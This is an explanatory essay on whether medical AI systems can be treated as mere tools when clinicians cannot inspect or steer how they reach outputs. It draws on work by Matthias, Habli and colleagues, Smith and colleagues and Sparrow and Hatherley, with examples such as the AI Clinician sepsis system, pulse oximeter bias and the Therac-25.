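# Can Medical AI Be Treated as a Mere Tool When Clinicians Cannot Control How It Reaches Its Outputs?

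## What does it mean to treat a medical AI system as a tool?

Medical artificial intelligence (AI) is software that takes data about a patient, such as a scan, a blood result or a typed history, and returns a diagnosis, an estimate of risk or a suggested treatment. Developers have built such systems since the 1950s, and hospitals now use them to read images, warn of drug interactions and answer clinical questions. Doctors, ethicists and the companies that sell the software mostly call it a tool. They usually mean that the person who uses the system is responsible for what happens to the patient. Critics object that the user often cannot follow or change how the system gets from a patient's data to a recommendation.

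*A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* (Holm, Stanton and Bartlett, 2021) describes a hypothetical case in which a junior doctor in a busy emergency department sees a patient with chest pain. She takes a history, examines the patient, and collects blood tests and an ECG (a tracing of the heart's electrical activity). Her department's guideline requires her to enter this information into a newly bought AI system, which she believes is a better diagnostician than the average cardiologist. The system gives condition A a likelihood of 76 per cent and recommends the treatment for A. It gives condition B 13 per cent, and eight rarer conditions, C to J, share the remaining 11 per cent. A fits the history and symptoms well enough, so she treats the patient for A. But the patient has E, and the treatment for A is very risky for people with E.

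In one sense, Holm and colleagues write, the decision was hers. In another, her working conditions and the instruction to have confidence in the system set her up to make it. They suggest that overruling the output might have felt to her like overruling a senior colleague on the telephone. (Their own conclusion is that patients like this one should get compensation without having to prove anyone's fault.)

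Holm and colleagues count the output as the system's error, though the percentages leave some room for doubt. If the system is well calibrated, 76 of every 100 patients who get a score of 76 per cent for A have A. About one in four have something else, so a wrong diagnosis here is compatible with a system that works as advertised. The step from probabilities to treatment looks more suspect. An even split of the last 11 per cent would give E between 1 and 2 per cent, but a small chance of a disastrous reaction can outweigh a large chance of benefit. The doctor cannot tell from the output whether the recommendation took that danger into account.

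### The tool model

The tool model is the view that a medical AI system is an instrument, with its user responsible for how it is used and its maker responsible for its defects. Savulescu and colleagues (2024) set out this view fairly fully in *Ethics of AI in Medicine*. They compare AI to a hammer and see little difference between using it and using a drug or a device. They say ultimate responsibility generally lies with the treating clinician, except for faults in the technology that she could neither have foreseen nor discovered. In their view, she deserves blame if she did not properly evaluate the system's performance, failed to explain its risks to the patient, or used it where it was not appropriate. They hold designers responsible for systems that are unsafe or whose limits the designers failed to make clear.

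By that standard, the junior doctor may well be blameless. She used a chest-pain system on a patient with chest pain, she followed her department's guideline, and she had some reason for her belief about the system's accuracy. One could still ask whether she should have thought harder about the other 24 per cent, or told the patient about it. But this form of the tool model is much less strict than the rule that clinicians are held responsible for every bad outcome.

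Developers say more bluntly that responsibility lies with the user. The terms of use of OpenEvidence, an information service for health professionals, make users "solely responsible for evaluating the information obtained". EBSCO's *Terms of Use for DynaMed, DynaMedex, Dynamic Health, DynaMed Decisions*, which cover a family of clinical reference products, assign all decisions to the user and decline to warrant that the information is accurate. This leaves the maker with little of the responsibility that the tool model assigns to it. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT for Clinicians* describes a product that supports professional judgement without replacing it, and leaves clinicians responsible for all care decisions. Companies write such terms partly to limit their own liability, so the terms are weak evidence about who should be responsible for what.

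Some hospital ethicists, who have less to gain from the view, also hold it. In *The Doctor Is Still the Boss in the AI Era* (Tomlin, 2023), Virginia Bartlett, assistant director of the ethics centre at the Cedars-Sinai hospital, says that AI "is not its own entity" and that the people who create it and the people who use it bear the burden of getting it right. The scoping review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* found thirteen papers that agree that the clinician remains responsible. Two others observed that vendors, developers and workflow designers increasingly influenced decisions for which clinicians remained responsible.

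Doctors seem to expect the rule. In *It's still 100% on me*, Mansi, Kim and colleagues (2026) showed 19 US physicians a mock-up of an AI system that recommends drugs and doses, and asked them to think aloud about working with it. One said that if the tool missed something really important, the physician would be responsible for "killing a patient", and the others shared the sentiment. The researchers found some of the physicians through their own networks, and nobody treated a real patient with the tool, so the interviews are better evidence of what clinicians think the rule is than of how they behave under it.

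Part of the case for the tool model is that AI systems lack the capacities that responsibility requires. *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* argues that a clinician cannot transfer accountability to something with no capacity for ethical judgement, and Verdicchio and Perin (2022), in *When Doctors and AI Interact*, reserve moral agency for humans, arguing that AI systems have neither autonomy nor sentience. If these arguments are right, any responsibility for harm falls on a human, but that human could be the manager who bought the system or the engineer who trained it rather than the clinician at the bedside. The tool model needs a further reason to hold the clinician responsible, and the obvious candidate is that she had control, since she could have decided otherwise.

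### Five points of control

"Control over the system" can mean several things, and people have it at different moments.

| Point of control | The choice at that point | Who has it in the chest-pain case |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption | Whether to buy the system, and for which patients | The hospital |
| Use | Whether to run it for this patient | The doctor, though the guideline leaves her little choice |
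| Input | Which data go in | The doctor, within what the system accepts |
| Process | How these data become this output | Nobody in the emergency department |
| Action | Whether to follow the output | The doctor |

Information that helps a hospital choose an AI system may not help a doctor judge a particular response. TechTarget reports that, according to OpenAI, physician advisers tried 6,924 conversations before the release of ChatGPT for Clinicians, and physicians rated 99.6 per cent of responses safe and accurate. A hospital that trusts the company's testing could reasonably use that figure in deciding whether to adopt the system, but a doctor cannot tell from it whether the response in front of her is among the other 0.4 per cent.

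Control over inputs also has limits. Researchers at Imperial College London built AI Clinician, an experimental system for treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It reads 48 features from the electronic patient record and recommends doses of fluids and of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, for each four-hour window. As Habli, Lawton and Porter (2020) point out in *Artificial intelligence in health care*, some fluid losses never reach the electronic record, so the system could recommend more fluid for a patient who is visibly waterlogged. The doctor at the bedside can see this decisive fact but has no field to enter it in. Where a system does accept free input, clinicians can steer it toward harmful recommendations as well as accurate ones (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026, *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*).

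"Local control" is a convenient label for the ability to inspect and steer the process that produces a particular output for a particular patient. Habli and colleagues describe the lack of it when they write that a clinician cannot directly change the system's internal decision-making once it is under way, and cannot be sure that its conclusions reflect her clinical intentions. "Local" distinguishes this control from the developers' control over the system in general. The developers chose the training data and the design, perhaps years earlier, but they do not steer the calculation for the patient with chest pain either.

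A doctor may also be able to inspect a system without being able to steer it, or the reverse. She might read all its rules but have no permission to change them, or reword a question to a chatbot and get a different answer without knowing why the wording mattered. She lacks full local control in both cases. A veto like the junior doctor's doesn't provide it either, because it only lets a doctor reject a recommendation at the point of action, after the system has produced it.

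### What the user can follow

How much a clinician can inspect depends heavily on the kind of system. Older medical AI followed explicit rules. Holm and colleagues give the example of a rule to order a chest X-ray if the patient has a temperature of 38.5 °C or more and coughs up green sputum. Anyone with medical training can read the rule, see that it applied, and notice if it should not have. But developers found it hard to make rule-based systems perform well enough to compete with clinicians.

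An image classifier works differently. Developers collect many pictures, say of moles, that people have already labelled malignant or benign. Training adjusts the numbers inside the model until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible, and developers then estimate its accuracy on a second labelled set that was not used in training. Nobody writes a rule about moles at any stage. According to Holm and colleagues, such a system is still transparent in principle, because one could trace every calculation from the picture to the output. The trace does not help, though, because the model is very complex and gives weight to image features that have no name in ordinary language.

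A system is opaque when its user cannot follow how it gets from input to output. This can happen because the system is complex, because the company keeps its algorithm secret, or because the user lacks training that another user has. Education can remove only the last of these causes, and perhaps not entirely. In *Artificial intelligence in clinical decision-making*, Smith, Birchley and Ives expect that as systems grow more complex, some outputs will always be too intricate for a human user to be reasonably expected to understand.

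A large language model, the type of system behind ChatGPT, learns from an enormous body of text to predict what text comes next. The reasons it gives for a diagnosis are also generated text and may not match the computation that produced the diagnosis, even though its prose replies can make it look like the easiest of the three to follow. Savulescu and colleagues think it seems impossible to constrain such models so that a human can easily understand them. But users do have more control over the input. They can add a detail, challenge the answer or ask again, none of which an image classifier normally allows.

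Regulation does not closely follow these technical differences. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., 2026) notes that regulators treat diagnostic AI in radiology as medical device software, while hospitals often develop emergency-department risk scores locally and without regulation. The generative AI used in primary care is often a general-purpose product that no medical regulator has assessed. Despite this variety, the US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that a clinician review and approve the output as a safeguard.

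### Three modes of use

A system's role in the clinic matters as well as its type. *Towards meaningful human control. Using artificial intelligence in clinical decision making* (Braun, Hummel and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes three modes.

In the conventional mode, the system takes patient data and returns a statement for the clinician to consider. Braun and colleagues compare such a system to a stethoscope or an ultrasound device. The chest-pain system works this way, as does ChatGPT for Clinicians, which OpenAI offers to verified clinicians in the United States for use at the time of care.

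In the integrative mode, the system requests and gathers data by itself, presents its result, and writes that result into the patient's record. A clear example in routine use is harder to find, but the closest is perhaps the system in *GPT-4o–Powered Preanesthetic AI*. It processes patients' data in batches before they meet the anaesthetist and drafts an assessment that includes suggestions for the anaesthetic plan and an estimate of the risk of death around the time of the operation. The draft enters the record only after an anaesthetist verifies and signs it. The paper is a validation study and does not establish that any hospital relies on the system day to day. Drug-interaction warnings in ordinary electronic records are in everyday use and partly fit this mode, since they draw on the record without a clinician's request.

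In the fully automated mode, no clinician takes part in the decision. Brown and Yamoah's *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* (2026) gives the example of CAD4TB, software that reads chest X-rays for signs of tuberculosis. Screening programmes in Tanzania and elsewhere use it where radiologists are scarce. An early validation in Tanzania found an area under the curve of 0.84, which means that the software scored a random patient with tuberculosis higher than a random patient without it about 84% of the time. Brown and Yamoah say that patients may be classified, and either sent for further tests or sent home, before any radiologist or clinical officer has looked at the output. They base this on published studies and deployment guidance, and did not observe the clinics.

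A system is advisory if a clinician must accept its output before anyone acts on it, and autonomous if people act on the output without a clinician reviewing the case. The first two modes are advisory and the third is autonomous, at least nominally. The mode depends on how the software is used, so the same X-ray software becomes advisory if a radiologist checks every result. An advisory system can also become more autonomous in practice. Brown and Yamoah describe semi-autonomous systems, where staff under pressure act on outputs that nobody has reviewed. Holm and colleagues doubt that "advisory" will always be accurate, given automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it oneself.

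### Senses of responsibility

"The clinician is responsible" is also ambiguous. Prospective responsibility is a duty to do something in the future, such as checking a dose before giving it. Retrospective responsibility is answerability for what has already happened. OpenAI's help page does not distinguish between them when it makes clinicians responsible for all care decisions and advises them to verify information independently. That advice sets a prospective duty, but it leaves open whether a doctor who followed it would still have to answer for a harm, and whether she could have followed it at all.

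*Beyond diagnostic accuracy* makes finer distinctions, listing causal, role, capacity and virtue responsibility alongside accountability. The junior doctor has causal responsibility because her order caused the harm, role responsibility because the patient was in her care, and capacity responsibility because she was a competent adult who could reason about what to do. These facts don't settle whether she deserves blame.

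Many philosophers hold that a person is to blame only if she meets two conditions, which Habli and colleagues trace back to Aristotle. The control condition is that she had enough control over the act or outcome, though losing control does not excuse her if her own recklessness caused the loss. The epistemic condition is that she understood enough about the act and its likely consequences, though ignorance does not excuse her if it came from negligence. For example, a doctor who misses an allergy because she never opened the chart should have known about it. The junior doctor did not know that the patient had E. Whether she should have known depends on what a careful person in her place could have found out with the time and output she had.

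Liability is a legal duty to compensate someone or undergo a sanction, and it can exist without moral blame. In England the injured patient might sue the hospital trust as the doctor's employer. A court could then order the trust to pay damages for a choice that none of its managers made, without deciding how much blame the doctor deserves.

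## Why is the clinician's lack of control over the process said to defeat the tool model?

The tool model holds the clinician responsible largely because she could have decided otherwise. Critics reply that choosing whether to follow an output gives her no control over how the AI produced it. Their argument has four steps.

1. A person who uses a tool answers for what happens because she controls what the tool does.
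2. That control has to include the process that yields the result, as well as the decision to use the tool or act on its output.
3. A clinician who uses a trained AI system can neither inspect nor steer the process that turns her patient's data into a recommendation.
4. So the usual ground for making her answer alone for the result is missing.

Several authors make this argument in their own words, and they disagree about how much follows from it.

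Step 1 fits ordinary equipment well. A nurse who sets an infusion pump to 100 millilitres an hour determines what the pump does. If she types 1,000 by mistake, the overdose is her error, and if she types 100 and the pump delivers 1,000, it is the manufacturer's. Errors can be assigned this way partly because, as Habli and colleagues note, developers define a pump's critical software tightly enough for it to behave predictably. It is harder to say whose error it was in the case of the junior doctor with the chest-pain patient. She entered the data she had, the software may have run exactly as its developers built it, and the patient still got a dangerous treatment.

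### Matthias's responsibility gap

The argument predates today's medical systems. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias starts from the rule that the operator is responsible for a machine while it works as the manufacturer specified, and the manufacturer is responsible when it does not. He argues that the operating manual transfers control from the manufacturer to the operator, because she learns from it how the machine will respond to what she does. The manual can be implicit, as with a candle. Nearly everyone knows how a candle behaves, so a man who burns his house down with one is responsible, but if the candle explodes, its manufacturer is responsible.

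Matthias then imagines a technician on Earth steering a vehicle on Mars. Radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive, a sandstorm hides the ground, and the vehicle falls into a hole. He thinks we would blame nobody and society would bear the loss. In a variant, the vehicle steers itself. It stores pictures of the ground it has crossed, with an estimate of how hard each stretch was to cross, and uses them to choose its route. When this vehicle falls into a hole, it does so without a command from the operator. The programmer can say that the algorithm was suitable and correctly written, and that the bad choice depended on data the vehicle collected after landing. Matthias calls this a responsibility gap, since no human had enough control over the machine's action to assume responsibility for it.

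In another of his examples, a program learns to find lung cancer cells in microscope images of biopsies, for use where no experienced pathologist is available. Its designers accepted more false alarms to make missed cancers very unlikely. A healthy person who gets a false alarm can suffer a good deal, but the programmer did the best he could. Matthias argues in a footnote that requiring an expert to verify every diagnosis would defeat the program's purpose, since nobody would need it where an expert was available.

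He also says that known error rates could not restore the operator's control, because a statistic about most lifts does not guarantee how any one lift will go. This seems too quick. A person who knows that a procedure harms one patient in a hundred can't control which patient it harms, but she does control whether to take the risk, and we often hold people responsible for the risks they take. Matthias needs step 2 to rule out this kind of responsibility, but he mostly assumes that step rather than arguing for it.

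Matthias's argument also relies on machines that keep learning, and so keep changing, while in use. Developers can prevent this by freezing a model when training ends. Freezing doesn't address his other complaint, which is that nobody can look up what information a neural network has stored or check what it lacks.

### The AI Clinician

Habli and colleagues illustrate the argument with the AI Clinician, an experimental sepsis system from Imperial College London. In septic shock, fluids alone cannot keep the patient's blood pressure up, and doctors disagree about the right balance between fluids and vasopressors. The system's developers hoped to learn a better balance from what had happened to earlier patients.

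*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* describes a system trained on 17,083 intensive care patients from Boston. Its developers divided each patient's stay into four-hour blocks and used the 48 recorded features to sort each block into one of 750 states, or clusters of similar patients. They then treated the illness as a Markov decision process, a mathematical model in which a patient moves from state to state, partly by chance and partly because of the treatment, and only the current state matters for what comes next.

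The system uses reinforcement learning to estimate the value of each possible set of doses for a patient in a given state, then recommends the set with the highest estimated value. It was trained to avoid deaths, so it has no target blood pressure. It recommends doses in broad bands. Habli and colleagues point out that, because its recommendations do not depend on the patient's earlier states, it could recommend sudden changes in vasopressor dose that go against usual practice.

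This system is perhaps less opaque than the argument implies. It has 750 states and one recommendation for each, so the finished policy amounts to a table with 750 rows, and a doctor could in principle read the row for her patient. She would learn what the system recommends for patients like him, but not why, in clinical terms, his readings put him in that row, or whether the patients who did well on those doses did well because of them. She also could not change the row.

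Habli and colleagues give two examples of what can go wrong. In the first, the system recommends more fluid for a waterlogged patient. This is puzzling, since the fluid losses missing from the record would by themselves leave a patient drier than the record suggests, but a record that omits what the doctor can see could mislead in either direction. In the second, a blood test returns a wildly abnormal value. A doctor might ignore it as a sampling or transcription error, while the system processes it like any other number.

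The blood test supports step 3 better than the waterlogged patient does. With the waterlogged patient, the doctor can see the swelling and reject the advice, so she can prevent the harm without access to the process. In the blood test example, though, the recommendation may look reasonable, and she cannot tell from the dose alone that it depends on a number she would have thrown out.

### What has become of the system

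Imperial College London's *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients* made the early claim that the AI Clinician matched or beat the human doctors' decision 98 per cent of the time. But this result came from old records, in which nobody had followed the system's advice. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) describes the system as well known and influential, and notes critics' objection that its recommendations often depart from bedside clinicians' best understanding.

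The developers answered some of their critics in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019). They described the work as a proof of concept and said they had never intended to publish a medical device. They had also restricted the system to decisions that doctors made fairly often. More than two thirds of its recommendations were actions that appeared at least 5% of the time in the training data. That rules out the most extreme suggestions, but 5% is a low threshold for counting an action as usual practice.

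Testing then moved slowly toward patients. *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (2022), by Festor, Jia and colleagues, including Habli, defined four clinical hazards in sepsis treatment and assessed the system against them. The Health Research Authority's *AI Clinician XP1* summary describes a study in two National Health Service (NHS) trusts in "shadow mode", meaning the doctors on duty did not see the results. An ethics committee approved the study in January 2022.

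A follow-up study, XP2, was to run the system in real time at the bedside in four London intensive care units. Doctors would say whether the suggested dose was appropriate, whether they would change their prescription because of it, and whether they would step in if a machine were about to give it automatically. The registry entry, dated February 2023 and copied at Syfrah (2023), lists a target of 64 participants, a planned end in June 2023 and an unknown status. It also describes XP2 as an observational feasibility study, so even complete results could not show that the advice saves lives. For this system, then, the predicament that Habli and colleagues describe is still mostly a prediction of what doctors would face.

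### "Only half of the picture"

Habli and colleagues accept that a clinician who makes the final decision meets the control and epistemic conditions for that decision. They call this "only half of the picture" because she has already delegated the interpretation of the data to the machine. Her decision then depends on an interpretation that she did not make and cannot follow. Workload and a growing habit of relying on the machine can also affect her decision.

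They think that calling the system advisory leads to a dilemma. If the clinician takes the time to form her own view of the best treatment, the system adds little. If she accepts its advice blindly, her control and understanding both weaken. This is close to Matthias's footnote about the pathologist, except that here the expert is present and short of time.

The dilemma is too stark, because a clinician can use advice without either redoing the work from scratch or accepting the advice uncritically. A second opinion can also help a clinician who has already done all the work, because a disagreement gives her reason to look again. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave 228 US critical care physicians written cases and advice from a different sepsis system, which was often poor in such complex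 cases. Physicians who saw a single recommended treatment chose one that experts rated optimal in 56.3% of decisions, compared with 31.8% if they had always followed the advice. When the advice was poor, they often chose a treatment one step away from the recommended one on a grid of fluid and vasopressor options.

So the claim that clinicians must either accept advice blindly or fully rework it looks wrong. There is a third way to use advice, and it can protect patients from a weak system. But physicians without any advice chose an optimal treatment 47.1% of the time, and the difference between that and 56.3% was not statistically significant. Some participants wrote that the advice made them think harder about the patient. If the benefit comes from that, they were redoing at least part of the work. The worry that the system adds little therefore remains, since the study does not clearly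 show that it helped them much.

### Smith, Birchley and Ives's no-win dilemma

In *Artificial intelligence in clinical decision-making*, Smith, Birchley and Ives describe the dilemma that this lack of control creates for clinicians. A company sells a system because it can find things that clinicians miss, but also warns clinicians to check its output. If the patient suffers, the clinician is at fault whether she followed wrong advice or rejected right advice. Since she can't examine the system's reasoning, she can't tell whether its advice is right. Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues (2026) describe the same "double bind" in US malpractice law in *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now*.

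Suppose, for illustration, that a clinician and a system each give a yes-or-no diagnosis for the same 100 patients. She gets 20 wrong, the system gets 10 wrong, and their errors are independent. They are both wrong about 2 patients and disagree about 26, of whom the system is right about 18 and she is right about 8. If she cannot tell these two groups apart, her best policy is always to defer to the system. She then makes the same 10 errors the system would make without her, so her power to overrule it adds nothing. If she could always tell which diagnosis was right when they disagreed, she would make only 2 errors.

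Given the same figures, "at fault" seems too strong. The clinician who always defers will misdiagnose 8 patients she would have diagnosed correctly by herself. But no policy open to her would have produced fewer errors, so it is hard to see why she should be blamed for those 8. Smith and colleagues would probably agree, since their complaint is about how others will judge her.

Clinicians also often have medical knowledge that can help them spot a model's error. Smith and colleagues recall a model that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia and treated asthma as a sign of lower risk. Hospitals had been sending asthmatic patients with pneumonia to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. Nobody deployed the model, but if a hospital had used it to decide whom to send home, any doctor who knew about asthma should have caught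 the error. The no-win dilemma applies fully only to errors that clinicians cannot detect in this way.

Smith and colleagues call the outputs of these systems "foreseeably unforeseeable". They partly have in mind systems that go on learning, whose advice for the same patient could change from one day to the next. The phrase also fits a system that no longer learns, because its makers know it will be wrong about some patients but cannot say which. Smith and colleagues use the point mainly against software companies. They adopt a test under which a person is responsible for a consequence if she acted freely and could reasonably have foreseen it. A company that chooses to sell the system can foresee that some outputs will be harmful and that clinicians will not catch them all, so a warning label does not pass all the responsibility to the user. They say the present arrangement makes the clinician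 a "moral crumple zone", who absorbs the blame as the front of a car absorbs a collision.

But the clinician can also foresee occasional errors, so foreseeability doesn't excuse her any more than it excuses the company. Any difference between them lies in how freely each acted. Smith and colleagues imagine a hospital that has bought a system on the advice of a national body, an insurer who expects doctors to use it, and a patient who asks for it. A doctor in that hospital could still refuse to use it, but she is under more pressure than the company was when it decided to sell.

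### Three different conclusions

Writers draw at least three conclusions from the lack of local control, and the evidence needed for each is different.

The most modest conclusion is that the clinician is not solely responsible. Smith and colleagues reach this conclusion. They want companies to share responsibility with clinicians, and they say explicitly that the clinician keeps part of it. If the four steps support any conclusion, they support this one. It counts against vendors' terms of use that leave all responsibility to the user. It is a much weaker objection to the tool model that Savulescu and colleagues defend, which already divides responsibility between makers and users.

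A stronger conclusion, which Matthias accepts for a growing class of machine actions, is that nobody is responsible. To reach it from the four steps, one must show that the developers, the hospital and the regulator also lacked the necessary control, and that none of them was careless earlier, when they still had choices. Habli and colleagues come close, writing that none of the actors "robustly" meets the traditional conditions of responsibility for the system's decisions, but this allows that some may meet them partly. They want to include developers and safety engineers in the assessment and to revise the idea of responsibility itself, rather than have everyone stop assigning it.

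The third conclusion, that the system is itself an agent, does not follow from the argument. A landslide is not an agent just because nobody controls it. Matthias writes that some errors "must be attributed to the machine itself", but he may mean only that the machine caused them, and the remedy he proposes is a change in human moral practice and law. Anyone who thinks that a medical AI system is an agent needs evidence about what the system can do.

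### Where the objections apply

The main objections attack different steps, so an answer to one of them may leave the others untouched.

| Step | Objection | What the critic can say back |
|---|---|---|
| 1. She answers for the tool because she controls it | She answers because she took charge of the patient | Taking charge creates duties, but a bad outcome need not mean that she failed in them |
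| 2. The control must include the process | Doctors use drugs and instruments without following every step of how they work, and the final decision is control enough | The final decision protects patients only if she can recognise bad advice |
| 3. She can neither inspect nor steer the process | Developers can build readable models or add explanations, and a chatbot's user can question it | Readable models may not be available for the task, and an explanation may not match the process |
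| 4. So the ground for making her answer alone is missing | She may have enough control even if she lacks full control | Then someone has to say how much is enough |

Smith and colleagues discuss an objection that draws on the first two rows. On this view, the clinician in charge has always had to weigh advice from many sources and catch the mistakes, and she is responsible for any she misses, whether they came from a colleague or a computer. Smith and colleagues reply that she can question a colleague's reasoning but not an opaque system's, so the objection assumes an ability she may not have. They concede that their argument would have "less bite" if systems could explain themselves adequately to clinicians, but they doubt this will happen.

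Their reply is strong where the advice is the only evidence about the point in dispute. It is weaker where the doctor can test the advice against what she sees in front of her, as with the waterlogged patient. How often doctors can do this is an empirical question, and nobody can settle it by analysing the concept of control.

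## Is a medical AI system like an instrument, a drug, a colleague or an agent?

A doctor who prescribes lithium cannot inspect or steer what the drug does in her patient's brain. She doesn't control the internal workings of a scanner or the chemistry of a blood test either, but people hold her responsible for how she uses all three. If responsibility for a result required local control, she would seem not to be responsible for many of the results of ordinary medicine. This is probably the strongest objection to the argument against the tool model, because anyone who accepts that argument has to explain what makes AI different.

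### Treatments that nobody fully understands

The philosopher Alex John London put the objection in terms of drugs. Sparrow and Hatherley (2019) quote two of his examples in *The promise and perils of AI in medicine*. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they have prescribed lithium to stabilise mood for half a century although nobody is sure why it works. These prescriptions were justified by good evidence that the drugs helped. The argument is that doctors can also justify relying on an AI system if there is equally good evidence that it helps.

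Medical history gives some reason to prefer tests to explanations. Surgeons long favoured radical mastectomy for breast cancer because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return, but trials later showed that this was false. In another trial, researchers gave beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer. They stopped the trial early because those people developed more cancer and died more often than the comparison group. In both cases doctors had a plausible explanation of why the treatment should work, and patients would have been better off if doctors had trusted it less.

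Some writers go further and say that favouring interpretable systems over more accurate ones may be a "lethal prejudice", a charge that Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) answer in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*. One can accept the comparison with lithium without going that far. It shows that a doctor may sometimes use what she does not understand, but she may still know less about an AI recommendation than about lithium.

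A doctor who prescribes lithium can look up who took part in the trials, how many of them improved and what side effects they had, and she can measure the level of the drug in her patient's blood. All this evidence is about one treatment, whereas a trial of an AI system tests a rule that gives different advice to different patients. Suppose that a system correctly diagnoses 95 of every 100 patients, but 5 of the 100 have an unusual form of their disease, and it is right about only 3 of those. A doctor treating one of these 5 may think that the output is 95 per cent reliable, when 60 per cent would be nearer the truth for this patient.

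Drug trials have a similar problem, since an average benefit can hide a group of patients whom the drug harms. The difference is one of degree, but it can be large, because an AI system may combine dozens of features of a patient, and the doctor often can't tell whether the patient belongs to a group for which the system is accurate.

Verdicchio and Perin claim that opaque AI differs from ordinary medical practice in more than degree. In ordinary practice, they say, the relevant knowledge usually exists, even if only in fragments, and the problem is who has it and how well the doctor explains it to the patient. An opaque AI system, they argue, replaces human reasoning with its own processing and gives neither doctor nor patient a useful causal account. This contrast holds for aspirin today but not for lithium, because nobody fully knows how lithium works. Their argument is stronger when they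 add, quoting Braun and colleagues, that such systems make it almost impossible to assess risks properly beforehand or to prove afterwards which wrongful act led to the damage. A blood sample can show that a patient died of too much lithium, but it may be much harder to show what went wrong inside a model with millions of parameters.

### The unforeseeable allergy

Sparrow and Hatherley also use the comparison with drugs to answer Matthias's claim that learning machines create a responsibility gap. They point out that doctors work with uncertainty all the time. A doctor cannot know whether a cancer will respond to a treatment. If it doesn't, and the patient dies, we ask whether what she knew at the time justified her choice. We can ask the same about her decision to rely on an AI system.

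Sometimes neither she nor the hospital nor the designer will have done anything wrong. Sparrow and Hatherley think this leaves no responsibility gap, just as there is none when a patient has an allergic reaction to a drug and nobody could reasonably have anticipated it. The patient has suffered a misfortune for which nobody is to blame. They think a gap would appear only if the machine had agency, or something close enough to it to be morally responsible at times for the outcome of its advice. In 2019 they did not expect such a system in the near future.

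This seems right as an answer to Matthias. He infers a gap from the fact that nobody could predict or control the particular error, and the same is true of the allergy. But the comparison covers only errors that nobody could reasonably have anticipated, and many AI errors may not be like that.

Doctors also manage drug allergies without understanding them very well. They ask about earlier reactions, record the answers in the chart and watch the patient after the first dose. They have no equally simple way to find out whether an AI system is about to fail for a particular patient. An allergic reaction often causes a visible rash or swelling, while a wrong diagnosis can go unnoticed for weeks because the patient's decline looks like the expected course of the disease. Doctors may therefore have less chance to prevent or limit the harm from an AI error.

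The junior doctor's chest-pain case fits the comparison badly. The treatment for A was very risky for people with E, and the system had listed E as a possible condition. That is closer to giving penicillin to someone who has a small chance of being allergic. The danger was presumably known to medicine, and the doctor, the hospital or the developer could have asked whether the likely benefit was worth the risk. If it was, they could defend the choice on those grounds without calling the result unforeseeable.

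The drug comparison also does not favour companies that leave everything to the user, since a drug company would be unlikely to persuade doctors that they were solely responsible for evaluating its pills. Sparrow and Hatherley say in a footnote that designers must try to reduce uncertainty about how the machine will perform in a given case, that doctors must consider the remaining uncertainty when deciding whether to defer to it, and that the makers and prescribers of drugs have the same duties.

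### Four supposed differences

Critics can still say that AI differs from drugs and instruments in ways that matter. They might point out that an instrument only provides a measurement, that people understand better how instruments fail, that AI systems change with updates, or that companies keep how their systems work secret. Such a difference matters here if it changes what someone could have known or done.

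The pulse oximeter is a good test case because hardly anyone doubts that it is a tool. This small clip estimates how much oxygen the blood carries by shining red and infrared light through a finger. Oxygen-rich blood absorbs the two kinds of light in a different proportion from oxygen-poor blood. The device calculates this proportion and converts it to a percentage, using a curve that the manufacturer fitted to blood samples from volunteers.

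**Measurement and advice.** The oximeter infers the oxygen level from two signals, using a rule that its makers derived from data on other people. An image classifier does something similar with far more numbers. Verdicchio and Perin discuss one case in between, a system that uses the dimensions of the corpus callosum, the band of nerve fibres joining the two halves of the brain, and flags scans for the doctor when the values fall outside a healthy range. One could call that output a measurement or a diagnosis.

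It is better to distinguish devices by how much interpretation they leave to the doctor. Hatherley (2020), in *Limits of trust in medical AI*, says that if AI systems became tools like stethoscopes, thermometers or blood pressure monitors, patients would still place their trust in the judgement of the doctor who interprets them. He expects many systems to go beyond this role, because developers want them to surpass doctors at diagnosis, prognosis and the choice of treatment. A temperature of 39 °C leaves the doctor with nearly all of the clinical reasoning still to do. If a system recommends treatment for a particular disease, she can either redo the reasoning herself or accept the recommendation. This difference doesn't match the boundary between AI and other devices, since an AI system that only counts cells leaves her about as much to interpret as an ordinary blood count.

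People did not know the oximeter's failures well enough, even though it is an old and simple device. In 2020 Michael Sjoding and colleagues at the University of Michigan reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that they had compared oximeter readings with oxygen levels in arterial blood, measured within ten minutes of each other. When the oximeter read 92 to 96 per cent, which would reassure many clinicians, the blood level was below 88 per cent, which is dangerously low, in 88 of 749 samples from Black patients (11.7 per cent) and 99 of 2,778 samples from White patients (3.6 per cent). In a second set of records, from intensive care units at 178 hospitals, the shares were 17.0 and 6.2 per cent.

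The researchers used recorded race instead of measuring skin colour, so these figures are an indirect estimate of the effect of skin pigment. Smaller studies had reported the problem since at least 1990, but many clinicians had not heard of it.

This example helps the defender of the tool model, because it shows that a familiar instrument can mislead its users about a particular group of patients for decades. But it also helps the critic. A nurse who saw a reading of 94 per cent could not tell from it that her patient was short of oxygen. The pattern showed up only when researchers compared thousands of readings with blood samples. Few people would hold the nurse responsible for the error because she used the device. They would ask why manufacturers and regulators had not tested it on more people with dark skin, or made the results better known. So the fact that something is a tool does not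 settle whether its user should answer for its hidden errors.

A device can also mislead a user who has evidence that it is wrong. Sparrow and Hatherley recall the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine that gave overdoses to six patients, some of whom died. Unlike the nurse with the oximeter, its operators had clinical signs that could have warned them, but they disregarded those signs because they trusted the machine over their own expertise.

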